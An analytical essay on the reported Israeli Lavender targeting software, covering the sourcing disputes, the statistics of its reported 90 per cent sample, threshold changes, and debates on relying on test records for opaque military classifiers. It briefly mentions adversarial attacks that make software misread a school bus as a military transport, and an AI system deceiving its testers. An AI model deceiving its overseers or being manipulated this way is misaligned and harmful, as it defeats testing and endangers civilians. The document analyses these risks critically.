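In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language sister publication Local Call published an investigation, which Green Social Thought reprinted, into a software system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that it scored the residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to armed groups. They said the army let officers act on its output after a manual check of several hundred cases found it correct in about 90 per cent of them. The Israeli military says Lavender is only a database and denies that it is a list of targets.

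### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long check of each man's role, address and movements. After Hamas led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target for bombing at home. The number of possible targets rose from dozens to tens of thousands, too many to check in the old way.

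Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, and people who scored above a threshold became potential targets. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't mention Lavender by name but lists characteristics that a machine of this kind could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

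At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of the people it had selected and put its accuracy at 90 per cent. After that, officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. A strike still needed an estimate of the harm to civilians.

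The officers gave different accounts of the timing. One said the army bombed junior members on a large scale only in the first week or two. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army began to target everyone Lavender had marked. If the first officer is right, much of this bombing came before the sample, so the 90 per cent figure can't have justified it.

### The military's answer

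In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database", used to cross-reference intelligence sources and keep information on members of armed groups up to date, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that he meets the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions. Commanders must also weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It did not mention the sample or give an accuracy figure in the reply.

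Lavender's existence is not in dispute. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended its use within days of the first reports. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cites a public explanation from June 2024 in which the military stressed that inclusion in the database did not by itself make someone a lawful target. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* quotes a fuller description from the military, which says that Lavender organises existing intelligence, produces no new intelligence or strike orders, and is never the sole basis for choosing a target, however accurate its output.

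The denial that any system makes such predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Colonel Yoav". He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His staff first used it in May 2021, ranking the results and setting a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions, so the denial could still be accurate if "identifies" refers only to those decisions.

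### The dispute in 2026

*NAZA*, a documentary by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, who had reported on Lavender in 2024, revived the argument in September 2026. It features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. According to The Times of Israel, one interviewee puts Lavender's error rate at 15 per cent and says that it attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. Fifteen per cent of those would be 9,000 to 10,500. These phone counts can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 37,000 people, because one person may have several phones. The newspaper also complains that viewers often can't tell whether more than one witness supports a claim.

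On 11 September the IDF objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. It issued a ten-page response on 1 October, after a representative had seen the film. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, quotes the IDF as saying that AI "has never independently selected targets" and that Lavender "is not a database of targets approved to strike". The IDF also argued that most interviewees knew only the early, intelligence stage of the process. An unnamed military source in JNS's *'No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm'* says this stage is followed by planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a reassessment as new information arrives.

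This objection carries more weight against claims about how commanders approved strikes than against the 90 per cent figure, because intelligence staff would know how a check of an intelligence list turned out. The film-makers also dispute the objection. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports their reply that some sources took part in final authorisations and that the film-makers checked testimony against classified documents. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims 'fundamental errors'* (2026) adds that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the underlying material.

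No outsider has established how accurate Lavender is. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that the one-in-ten error rate comes from sources' accounts of an internal assessment, not from an independent audit. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about the paper, they say they relied on investigative journalism, so their paper isn't separate confirmation.

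The sample, its result, the 37,000 names, the changes in the threshold and the 20-second check therefore all come from unnamed sources. The lecture and the book support the claim that Israeli intelligence developed software of this type, but not the claim that a 90 per cent score governed its use.

### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose the officers' account is right and the sample contained 300 people. If the sample was random, the 95 per cent margin of error is

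1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way. If 90 per cent of the names on a list of 37,000 were right, about 3,700 people would be on it wrongly. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. A sample of 1,200 would halve the margin to 1.7 points.

The film's figure of 15 per cent falls outside this range. If both figures describe the same list and the same kind of mistake, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The sources may have been describing different lists or using different definitions, or one of them may be wrong.

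This kind of check measures the share of listed people who belong on the list, but not how many militants the software missed. A high score also does not mean few victims, because in a population of 2.3 million, wrongly listing fewer than 2 in every 1,000 civilians can still produce 3,700 wrong names.

The later check that targets were male could have raised the accuracy above 90 per cent. If half the wrong names in the sample belonged to women, removing them would leave 90 correct names in every 95, or about 95 per cent. But the check would not catch mistakes that arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the officer who described the check said these were most of Lavender's mistakes.

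The same officer defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That argument is reasonable if analysts under the same pressure would have made more mistakes than the software, but he gave no error rate for the analysts.

### What counted as correct

+972 says in one passage that the sample showed 90 per cent accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the result meant 10 per cent of the targets were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza, and its administration employed police and civil defence workers. One source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, should count as an operative.

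The choice could change the result far more than the size of the sample. In this invented example, the same 300 people are judged by three definitions:

| Who counts as correct | Correct in 300 | Accuracy | Wrong names in 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone affiliated with Hamas | 270 | 90% | 3,700 |
| Past or present members of the military wing | 240 | 80% | 7,400 |
| Present members of the military wing | 225 | 75% | 9,250 |

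If the checkers used the first definition, they could examine all 37,000 names, eliminating sampling error, and still report 90 per cent accuracy. A commander who took this to mean that 90 per cent of the people named were current fighters would underestimate the number of errors by more than half.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The software would then learn to look for people who communicate like civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same definition, they would have marked those people as correct identifications.

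### Who checked, and against what

The intelligence organisation seems to have assessed its own list. Ynet, an Israeli news site, attributes the 90 per cent accuracy figure to "the intelligence unit" that did the sampling. The unit's staff had the access and language skills needed for the task, but they also worked under pressure to produce targets.

The checkers needed a reliable source to compare the names against, which statisticians call a reference standard. In a fuze test the standard is whether the fuze explodes, but for junior members of Hamas it is much less certain, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war, according to a senior officer who spoke to +972. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as the software, both would misidentify a civilian using a militant's old phone as a militant.

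Suppose only 80 per cent of the listed people are really militants. The checkers recognise all of them, but also accept half of the wrong names. The apparent accuracy is

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90

and 7,400 of the 37,000 would be on the list wrongly, twice as many as the score suggests. The Mark 14's depth recorder hid the torpedo's error in much the same way, by sharing it. Errors in the reference standard can also make software look worse than it is. If the checkers failed to recognise one real militant in ten and made no other mistakes, a perfect list would score 90 per cent.

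Unresolved cases also make the accuracy figure uncertain. If staff could reach a verdict on only 240 of the 300 people and found that Lavender had classified 216 of them correctly, they could report 90 per cent accuracy. The true figure for all 300 could be anything from 72 to 92 per cent, depending on the other 60.

A better test would mix in people the software had not selected and hide the scores from the checkers. Otherwise the checkers know that the software has marked everyone they examine, which may influence how they judge doubtful cases.

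### When the threshold moved

The senior officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He added that the army at times also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then began to list police officers and civil defence staff. Either change alters who is on the list, even without retraining the software. The reporting doesn't give the threshold in use when staff drew the sample.

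For illustration, suppose the list held 20,000 names when the sample was taken and 90 per cent were correctly identified, so 2,000 were wrong. A lower threshold then adds 17,000 people with weaker scores. Only 60 per cent of them are correctly identified, which adds 6,800 errors. The list of 37,000 now has 8,800 errors and is 76 per cent accurate, although the original sample was sound and the software hasn't changed.

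The war itself could have had a similar effect. One source said people in Gaza changed phones all the time, lost them or gave them to relatives. Many also had to move repeatedly to survive. If Lavender used the characteristics listed in the Unit 8200 book, these changes could have raised their scores.

### A failure that looks like a hit

If 1,000 bombs have fuzes that are 90 per cent reliable, about 100 will fail to explode, and people on the ground can find and count them, as searchers in Lebanon did with the M85. If 1,000 bombs kill 1,000 men from a list that is 90 per cent right, about 100 of the men will have been wrongly listed, but every bomb will have exploded where it was aimed. Someone who counts each dead man on the list as a militant will record 1,000 successes and see no sign of the errors. Crews who fired the Mark 14 at least knew that something was wrong, because its duds usually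 looked like misses.

The officers said that in earlier wars, intelligence staff checked who had died in a strike, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. They said the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time and received only a report on whether the building had been destroyed. The military replied in October 2026 that it does assess the results of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and that these assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Both accounts could be true if the reviews covered only a small share of the strikes.

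TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish account of a later +972 article, reports that the army recorded everyone Lavender had marked and a strike had killed as a "terrorist". This would have made the software's errors impossible to audit, but the account is weak evidence for the practice because it is second-hand and partisan.

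Finding out who died in a strike could show whether it had killed the intended target, but not whether he had belonged to Hamas. Three sources knew of a case in which a bomb hit a family's home while the target was somewhere else, a mistake that such a check could reveal. To learn whether a man killed as a target had belonged to Hamas, someone would have to investigate him again, using evidence other than the data that had put him on the list.

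## Whether the old practice is a precedent for opaque classifiers

If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, their army used a sampled accuracy of 90 per cent much as earlier armies used the reliability of a fuze. Once someone had checked the product and found it good enough, its users stopped asking how it worked. Commanders have relied on test figures this way for more than a century. It was safe when the weapon and its test met six conditions, and the earlier cases show what happened when one was missing.

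### Six things behind a useful figure

| What makes a test figure safe to use | Where it held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The figure measures what the commander is deciding | Kill probability for a chosen bridge | Lavender |
| The conditions that matter are few, and crews can check them before firing | The 105 mm howitzer | Vehicle recognition in radar images |
| Errors stay near the aim point | Artillery scatter | The Tornado |
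| Errors are independent of each other | Round-to-round scatter | The Patriot batteries and the F/A-18 |
| The tested item stays the same, and the enemy cannot exploit it | Shells of one model | A retrained network |
| People see failures and correct them | Observed artillery fire | The Mark 14, and Lavender |

A commander who orders an attack on a bridge has already chosen the target and only needs to know how many bombs it will take. An officer who acts on a classifier's output is still deciding whether a person or vehicle is a target. Lavender's 90 per cent figure would have helped with that decision only if the checkers had used the legal meaning of a fighter, and the sources do not make clear whether they did.

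Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) divides weapons along similar lines. Shells and most bombs strike at a time and place a person has chosen, while other weapons strike a kind of thing wherever and whenever a sensor detects it. The landmine is the simplest of these sensor-triggered weapons, which are much older than machine learning. Its pressure plate is a crude classifier. A mine that goes off at 10 kg will do so under a soldier, a farmer or a child, and improving the fuze only makes the injury more certain. Almost no one on foot will trigger a mine set to 150 kg, but it may still destroy a tractor.

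The landmine is therefore a closer precedent for a classifier than the artillery shell, and governments did not consider its fuze tests enough reason to accept it. As Article 36 points out, various treaties and national policies prohibit or restrict landmines, separate rules cover naval mines, and States have limited the number and active life of submunitions that find targets with sensors. Missile defence systems met much less objection. Anyone who cites the old practice as a precedent has to include the restrictions on mines and submunitions.

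The howitzer crew could check the propellant and the weather before firing. In vehicle recognition, ten conditions produced almost ten million combinations, and the enemy controls some of those conditions.

Distance protects people from a shell's scatter but not from being misidentified. Keeping the Tornado well away from Iraqi missiles would not have helped, because the battery aimed at the Tornado itself. Commanders can restore some of the protection by confining a weapon to a small area. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, imagines an autonomous weapon that clears an enemy trench within a fixed boundary and a short period. Gunners who shell a trench don't judge each occupant separately, and he suggests that the machine arguably needn't either. This holds only if everyone inside the boundary is a lawful target. A soldier who is trying to surrender is not a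 lawful target, although shelling the trench could kill him too.

Random scatter averages out over a salvo, but copies of one program, given similar sensor data, will tend to make the same mistake. The two Patriot batteries that agreed about the F/A-18 were both wrong, possibly because of the same interference.

The tested system may also change. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that a system that keeps learning in service can develop behaviour that testers never saw. He also describes attacks that alter an object's appearance so that software mistakes a school bus for a military transport. Enemies interfered with older weapons too. Demagnetising a ship could stop the Mark 14's magnetic exploder from working, but it couldn't redirect the torpedo to a hospital ship.

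An artillery observer can see where a round lands and correct the next one. Errors were harder to recognize with the Mark 14 torpedo, because its duds looked like misses. The same problem would arise with Lavender, because a strike on a man it had wrongly listed would have looked like a success.

These six points do not separate old weapons neatly from new ones. The Mark 14 was wholly mechanical and electrical, and its test record was close to worthless. The Tomahawk cruise missile depends on software, yet it does well on most of the six points. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, cites it as a safe case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The missile compares the scene below it with stored images, without machine learning, and flies to a fixed, well-mapped target that people have chosen. The Tomahawk, too, would have hit the embassy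 in Belgrade if planners had given it the same coordinates.

### The case for trusting a good record

A defender of the precedent can accept that classifiers differ from shells and still argue that commanders answer for the effects they could reasonably have foreseen, and that tests are how anyone foresees what a weapon will do. Knowing how the weapon works matters only if it improves the forecast, and after enough realistic tests it may add little. Armed forces already rely on soldiers and dogs because of how they performed in training, although nobody can inspect their minds. On this argument, a commander may also rely on a thoroughly tested classifier because of how it performed.

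Wood supplies most of these steps but doesn't reach the conclusion. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* he imagines an opaque military system that works as intended in a great many test conditions, without exception. He thinks people would be right to call it capable, and that each further test it passed would give them more reason to call it reliable. But if it were tested in a thousand conditions without a failure, those would be only about one in 9,800 of the combinations worked out for vehicle recognition. The value of the record depends on whether those thousand were the ones that mattered.

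He is also sceptical of software that explains its own answers. Users who catch it giving a wrong explanation may trust it less than if it had given none, and a convincing explanation can make users ignore a justified suspicion. He accepts, though, that explanations might help someone who already knows the system well. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) put transparency first in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*.

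Wood also argues that no single reliability score can describe a weapon for all purposes. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a temperate forest, more often still in a swamp, and most of all in a sandy desert. A trained marine keeps sand out of the breech and so gets better results there than a novice would. Reliability therefore depends on the task, the place and the person using the weapon. This argument is a good answer to critics who call all autonomous weapons unreliable, and an equally strong objection to an officer's reliance on a single figure of 90 per cent.

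The claim that people are opaque has experimental support. In *I, Black Box* (2019), Kovite, a lawyer at the American Red Cross and an officer in the US Army Reserve, describes a study in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They attributed the choice to the box or to their mother's habits, and none mentioned the words. In another study, people picked the more attractive of two photographed women. The experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected, and they noticed only a quarter of the time. When they didn't notice, they readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

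Kovite connects this research to two American attacks in Afghanistan. In 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week thought they saw men building a fighting position, at least one of them with a weapon on his back. They called in aircraft, which struck girls cutting grass with sickles. In 2015, a gunship crew asked whether the people around a building in Kunduz might be civilians. Forces on the ground replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the people there were hostile. The building was a hospital, and the attack killed about 40 civilians. Kovite thinks a well-designed algorithm might have avoided such errors. However, she is arguing for software that provides explanations for its outputs, so she can't be cited for the view that opacity is harmless.

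### Certification in place of control

Cummings doubts that a person who must decide within seconds, under stress, provides much meaningful control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators in one inquiry counted 130 human errors that contributed. Because of such errors, Cummings would rather have people do the important work beforehand, by certifying both the target and the weapon.

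She would have a senior decision-maker certify that the target is legitimate and specify the conditions under which it remains so. For targets that move or appear without warning, testers would then have to show that the weapon identifies them significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She would place the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed services, and end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents. If a weapon passed, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

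This is the most demanding version of the case for test records, and in 2019 she did not think machine-learning weapons could meet its standard. Image software of the time failed when a familiar vehicle lay on its side, and engineers could not predict such mistakes or test for them properly. Software has improved since, but the American soldiers' results with snow are from 2024.

Proving that software is better than people also takes a lot of testing. Suppose soldiers misidentify 1 object in 100 and the software 1 in 200. A trial would need about 4,700 cases each for the soldiers and the software to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Testers would have to repeat the trial for every condition in which they wanted to claim that the software was better.

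A single trial that mixes conditions is cheaper but can be misleading. In this invented example, the software wins overall because nine tests in ten take place in clear weather:

| Errors | Clear weather | Snow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Soldiers | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |

If an army certified the software on the figures in the last column and then fought a winter campaign, it would make three times as many mistakes as it would with soldiers alone. Cummings's phrase "in similar circumstances" rules this out, provided the certifiers know to assess performance in snow separately.

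### A missile that predictably hits the wrong thing

Many weapons fail their users without malfunctioning. Wood's example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally locks onto the strongest radio source in the cone its seeker covers, flies to it and destroys it. The missile usually cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one, so if someone fires it where both are present, it may well destroy the civilian one.

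He describes this as predictable misbehaviour. The missile did what its designers built it to do, and the person who used it in the wrong place was at fault. Calling the missile unreliable would obscure that person's negligence.

Wood is right about where the blame lies, but the example also shows that the user needed to know how the missile picks its target. Suppose testers fire 20 of these missiles at 20 military radars on an empty range, and 19 hit, a record of 95 per cent. Near a town with a more powerful civilian transmitter, the missile may home in on the transmitter every time. A commander can't foresee this from the test record alone, but could if he or she knew that the missile seeks the strongest signal, even without knowing anything about its circuits.

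A classifier with millions of weights may have no rule that anyone could state in a sentence. Its users might still learn from experience where it goes wrong, which is how Wood expects people to manage opaque systems. He and the campaigners at Article 36 disagree mainly about whether that experience is a good enough substitute for the rule.

### What the user should be able to explain

Article 36 uses the term "target profile" for the conditions that make a weapon strike. The profile never matches the intended targets exactly. If it is too narrow, the weapon will not strike some real targets, and if it is too broad, it will strike other things. Suppose a weapon strikes anything with the heat of a vehicle engine, and an area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 40 civilian cars and lorries. Even with a perfect sensor and a perfect warhead, four in five vehicles it may strike are civilian. A commander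 who knows the profile can see this and choose another weapon.

In the group's podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Richard Moyes says that users need not understand every line of code. He points out that none of the speakers fully understood the online platform they were talking over. But he says the user of a weapon should be able to explain, before using it, what external conditions will trigger it. If developers have trained software to find tanks and don't know which features it responds to, the user can only say that it attacks things that look like tanks, which Moyes doesn't accept as an explanation. The group would prohibit weapons whose triggers people can't effectively understand, and weapons that can change their triggers after they are switched on.

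Holland Michel's study for UNIDIR starts from a similar expectation, that AI should do what people expect and do so "for intelligible reasons". The reasons matter because nobody will ever test every condition, and they help people predict how a classifier will behave in the untested ones. If two classifiers were known to make the same mistakes at the same rates in every condition, they would be equally safe, even if nobody understood them.

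Wood would reply to Article 36 that a dog's handler can't state what triggers the dog either. The handler knows from long experience when the dog is likely to bite, and armed forces accept that. Wood also thinks the comparison makes it clear that an AI system's handler should answer for what the system does, just as a dog's handler answers for the decision to take off the muzzle.

Moyes anticipates a version of this and objects that an organisation can always name somebody to take the blame, but if that person doesn't understand the weapon, the blame has little to do with moral responsibility. When a bomb has a mechanical fault, the person who dropped it in good faith isn't held responsible, and investigators turn to the manufacturer. His objection defeats a version in which an army appoints a handler after a week's course, but not Wood's proposal, which calls for handlers who know their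 systems very well.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asked in a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons that people cannot direct at a specific military objective.

Boothby leaves the question open. The rule as usually quoted does not mention explanation. A rocket may be too inaccurate to aim at one building in a city even if everyone understands its physics. An opaque classifier that almost never chose a civilian object might satisfy the rule better than such a rocket. The difficulty is that the commander needs evidence that the classifier will be that accurate where the attack will happen.

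He also asks whether good test results are enough if the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, as the network that recognised vehicles from the ground around them did. Buchan thinks that a system with an excellent record and no technical explanation may owe its success to "more luck than judgement". The network was lucky because the test conditions happened to suit it, not because the sample was small, so it would get the same score if testers repeated the test a hundred times.

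The defender's best reply is that tests can also expose wrong reasons. Blanking out the vehicles showed that the network could use the background, without anyone having to interpret its internal weights. But someone had to suspect the background before thinking to run that test.

Boothby accepts that people make mistakes as well, perhaps more as war speeds up. But he thinks others can identify a person's error, understand it and learn from it. With an AI system they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. Kovite's studies weaken this contrast, because people can sincerely give a false account of their own reasons. Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns also struggled to establish why the crews had judged as they did.

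Software even has an advantage over soldiers here. If it recorded its sensor data, investigators can rerun the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time. They can't recreate a soldier's decision this way. But a weapon that destroys itself on impact will leave no such record unless it has already transmitted one.

Boothby expects governments to treat trust in these systems as a matter of degree and to set thresholds for different uses. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, while other uses of force might require a high score. *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a summary of Holland Michel's study, lists standard measures of both qualities among its recommendations. Such grades would help a buyer compare systems, but a commander given a score of eight still wouldn't know whether it applied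 in the desert. A single reliability figure for Wood's rifle would have the same weakness.

### How far the dog analogy goes

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood argues that familiarity matters more than transparency. An owner may trust a pet more than an animal psychologist does, even though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can name the fault. Wood wants the future handlers of an AI system to take part in its training, see its mistakes and try hard to trick or break it.

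One of his examples is especially relevant to test scores. A Labrador trained for hunting and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch an object on command, but the hunting dog bolts towards it, while the guide dog takes care not to put its owner in danger. A tester who counted only successful retrievals would give them the same score, though someone who had trained them would know that the guide dog is the safer one to take near a road.

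Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A dog makes mistakes out of fear or excitement, which a handler may be able to anticipate. Software fails for other reasons, such as bad training data or data an enemy has corrupted. Its mistakes more often point to a fault in the whole system, and a network can spread one fault to many weapons.

Suppose each of 1,000 dogs has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong person on a given day. If their errors are independent, there will be about 10 wrong attacks a day, and more than 25 will be very rare. Now suppose 1,000 drones with the same software each attack once a day, and on one day in 100 the light makes all of them attack the wrong person. The long-run average is still 10 wrong attacks a day, but there are none on most days and 1,000 on a bad day, before anyone can withdraw the drones.

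Familiarity also takes time. A dog stays much the same from one day to the next, but if developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, its handler may have to get to know it again after each update.

Wood offers no experiment showing that handlers can predict an opaque classifier's mistakes, but one would be easy to run. A tester could show a handler 100 images with the classifier's answers, 90 of them right, and ask the handler to mark the 15 answers that seem most doubtful. If those 15 include 8 of the 10 errors, only 2 of the remaining 85 answers are wrong, an error rate of 2.4 per cent instead of 10. If the handler does no better than chance, the rate stays at about 10 per cent. An army could use such a test to decide whether its handlers had the feel for the system that Wood describes. The images would have to be unlike those the handlers had trained with.

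Wood and Rebera's default is not to deploy an opaque system at all, which is more cautious than the dog analogy might suggest. They allow an exception if a commander expects to run out of judgement, which they treat as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. Even then, the commander should first look for systems with known rules, or for subordinates who can take over some of the work. They imagine a commander who faces attacks on several fronts and hands the opaque system a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles and drones.

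This order of preference is sensible, but the exception applies when the commander has the least attention to spare for setting limits, so someone would have to work them out long before the attack. Patriot also had the narrow task of stopping incoming missiles in 2003, and it classified the Tornado as one of them.

### What testers need and what commanders need

A possible compromise is for testers to learn as much as they can about how the classifier works, so they know which conditions to test. They would then give commanders limits on its use that can be applied without that knowledge.

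Artillery already worked like this. The ballisticians at Aberdeen knew the equations of motion and the gunners knew how to correct for the day's conditions, so the commander could leave both to them. The Mark 14 torpedo shows why testers need to understand how a weapon works. If Newport's staff had thought harder about how the exploder used the earth's magnetic field, they would have had reason to test it nearer the equator. Repeating their usual test many more times would not have revealed the problem.

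The shooting down of the Tornado supports the other half of the division. Testers knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew needed them to say so in a sentence. The crew could have used a warning about descending aircraft without seeing the classification code.

The compromise gives testers a very hard job, because Boothby says they must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly and test for them all. His examples include bias, manufacturing faults, hacking and deception by the system itself. He adds that testers should check whether the system reliably alerts its operator when it isn't working as designed. But nobody can know that such a list is complete for an opaque classifier. UNIDIR (2021) uses the phrase "known unknown" for the failures that common data problems cause. People can expect these failures but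 can't specify them.

Testers can add to the list without fully understanding the network. They can blank out parts of an image, change one feature at a time, and pay outsiders to try to fool the software. Wood's handlers, who have practice in breaking the software, would also be useful at this stage.

More than 170 States have accepted a treaty duty to review whether a new weapon would break international law, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to do so. He thinks reviewers who remain unsatisfied with an AI system may have to restrict it to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to direct human control. If no restriction is enough, the weapon should not be used.

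A restriction helps a commander only if somebody can check it before the attack. "Do not use on data unlike the training data" would be correct and useless. These are invented examples of how testers might do better:

| What the testers find | Limit for the commander |
|---|---|
| The network relies partly on the ground around a vehicle | Use only over the types of terrain marked on the map |
| Accuracy drops sharply at steep angles | Keep the sensor between 20 and 35 degrees below the horizontal |
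| The score belongs to one version of the software | Check the version number before launch |
| The weapon wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other vehicles | Use only where there are no more than 47 other vehicles for each tank |

The last limit comes from a short calculation. Assume that the software recognises 90 per cent of tanks and that the commander wants at least 95 per cent of its "tank" answers to be right. With N other vehicles for each tank,

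share of "tank" answers that are right = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.001 × N)

The probability that a vehicle classified as a tank really is one stays above 95 per cent as long as there are no more than 47 other vehicles for each tank. On a busy road with 500 other vehicles for each tank, it is 64 per cent. A staff officer with a recent traffic count can apply the limit without knowing what a false positive rate is. The limit holds only if the traffic looks like the vehicles in the test and errors don't come in clusters.

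How long the weapon is allowed to operate also matters. Wood points out that a sandstorm can make a weapon unreliable within an hour, so a check made at launch may not cover a long flight. *Command Responsibility* (2021) would require designs that let commanders understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, restrict at least the time and space in which it operates, and effectively investigate the causes of any unexpected action. The first two requirements fit the division well. To meet the third, the commander needs access to people who can find a cause, as Lockwood's men did when they took a dud torpedo apart.

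Commanders would still need some understanding of their own. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control on what the operator and the commander know of the weapon's functions and effects. They should at least know which situations the testers did not try, so that they can recognise an unfamiliar one and refrain from using the weapon. A list of limits that leaves out these untested situations could encourage them to treat everything not on it as safe.

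Wood, Rebera and Moyes are closer here than their conclusions suggest, because they all want the commander to know the weapon's likely mistakes rather than its code. Moyes could still object that the limits in the table describe where the software has worked, not what triggers it. Testers may have tried it on lorries, buses and tractors but never on a combine harvester with its unloading pipe extended like a gun. A commander attacking an isolated trench could reasonably accept that gap, since there would be little else for the weapon to mistake for a target, but accepting it on farmland at harvest time would be reckless.
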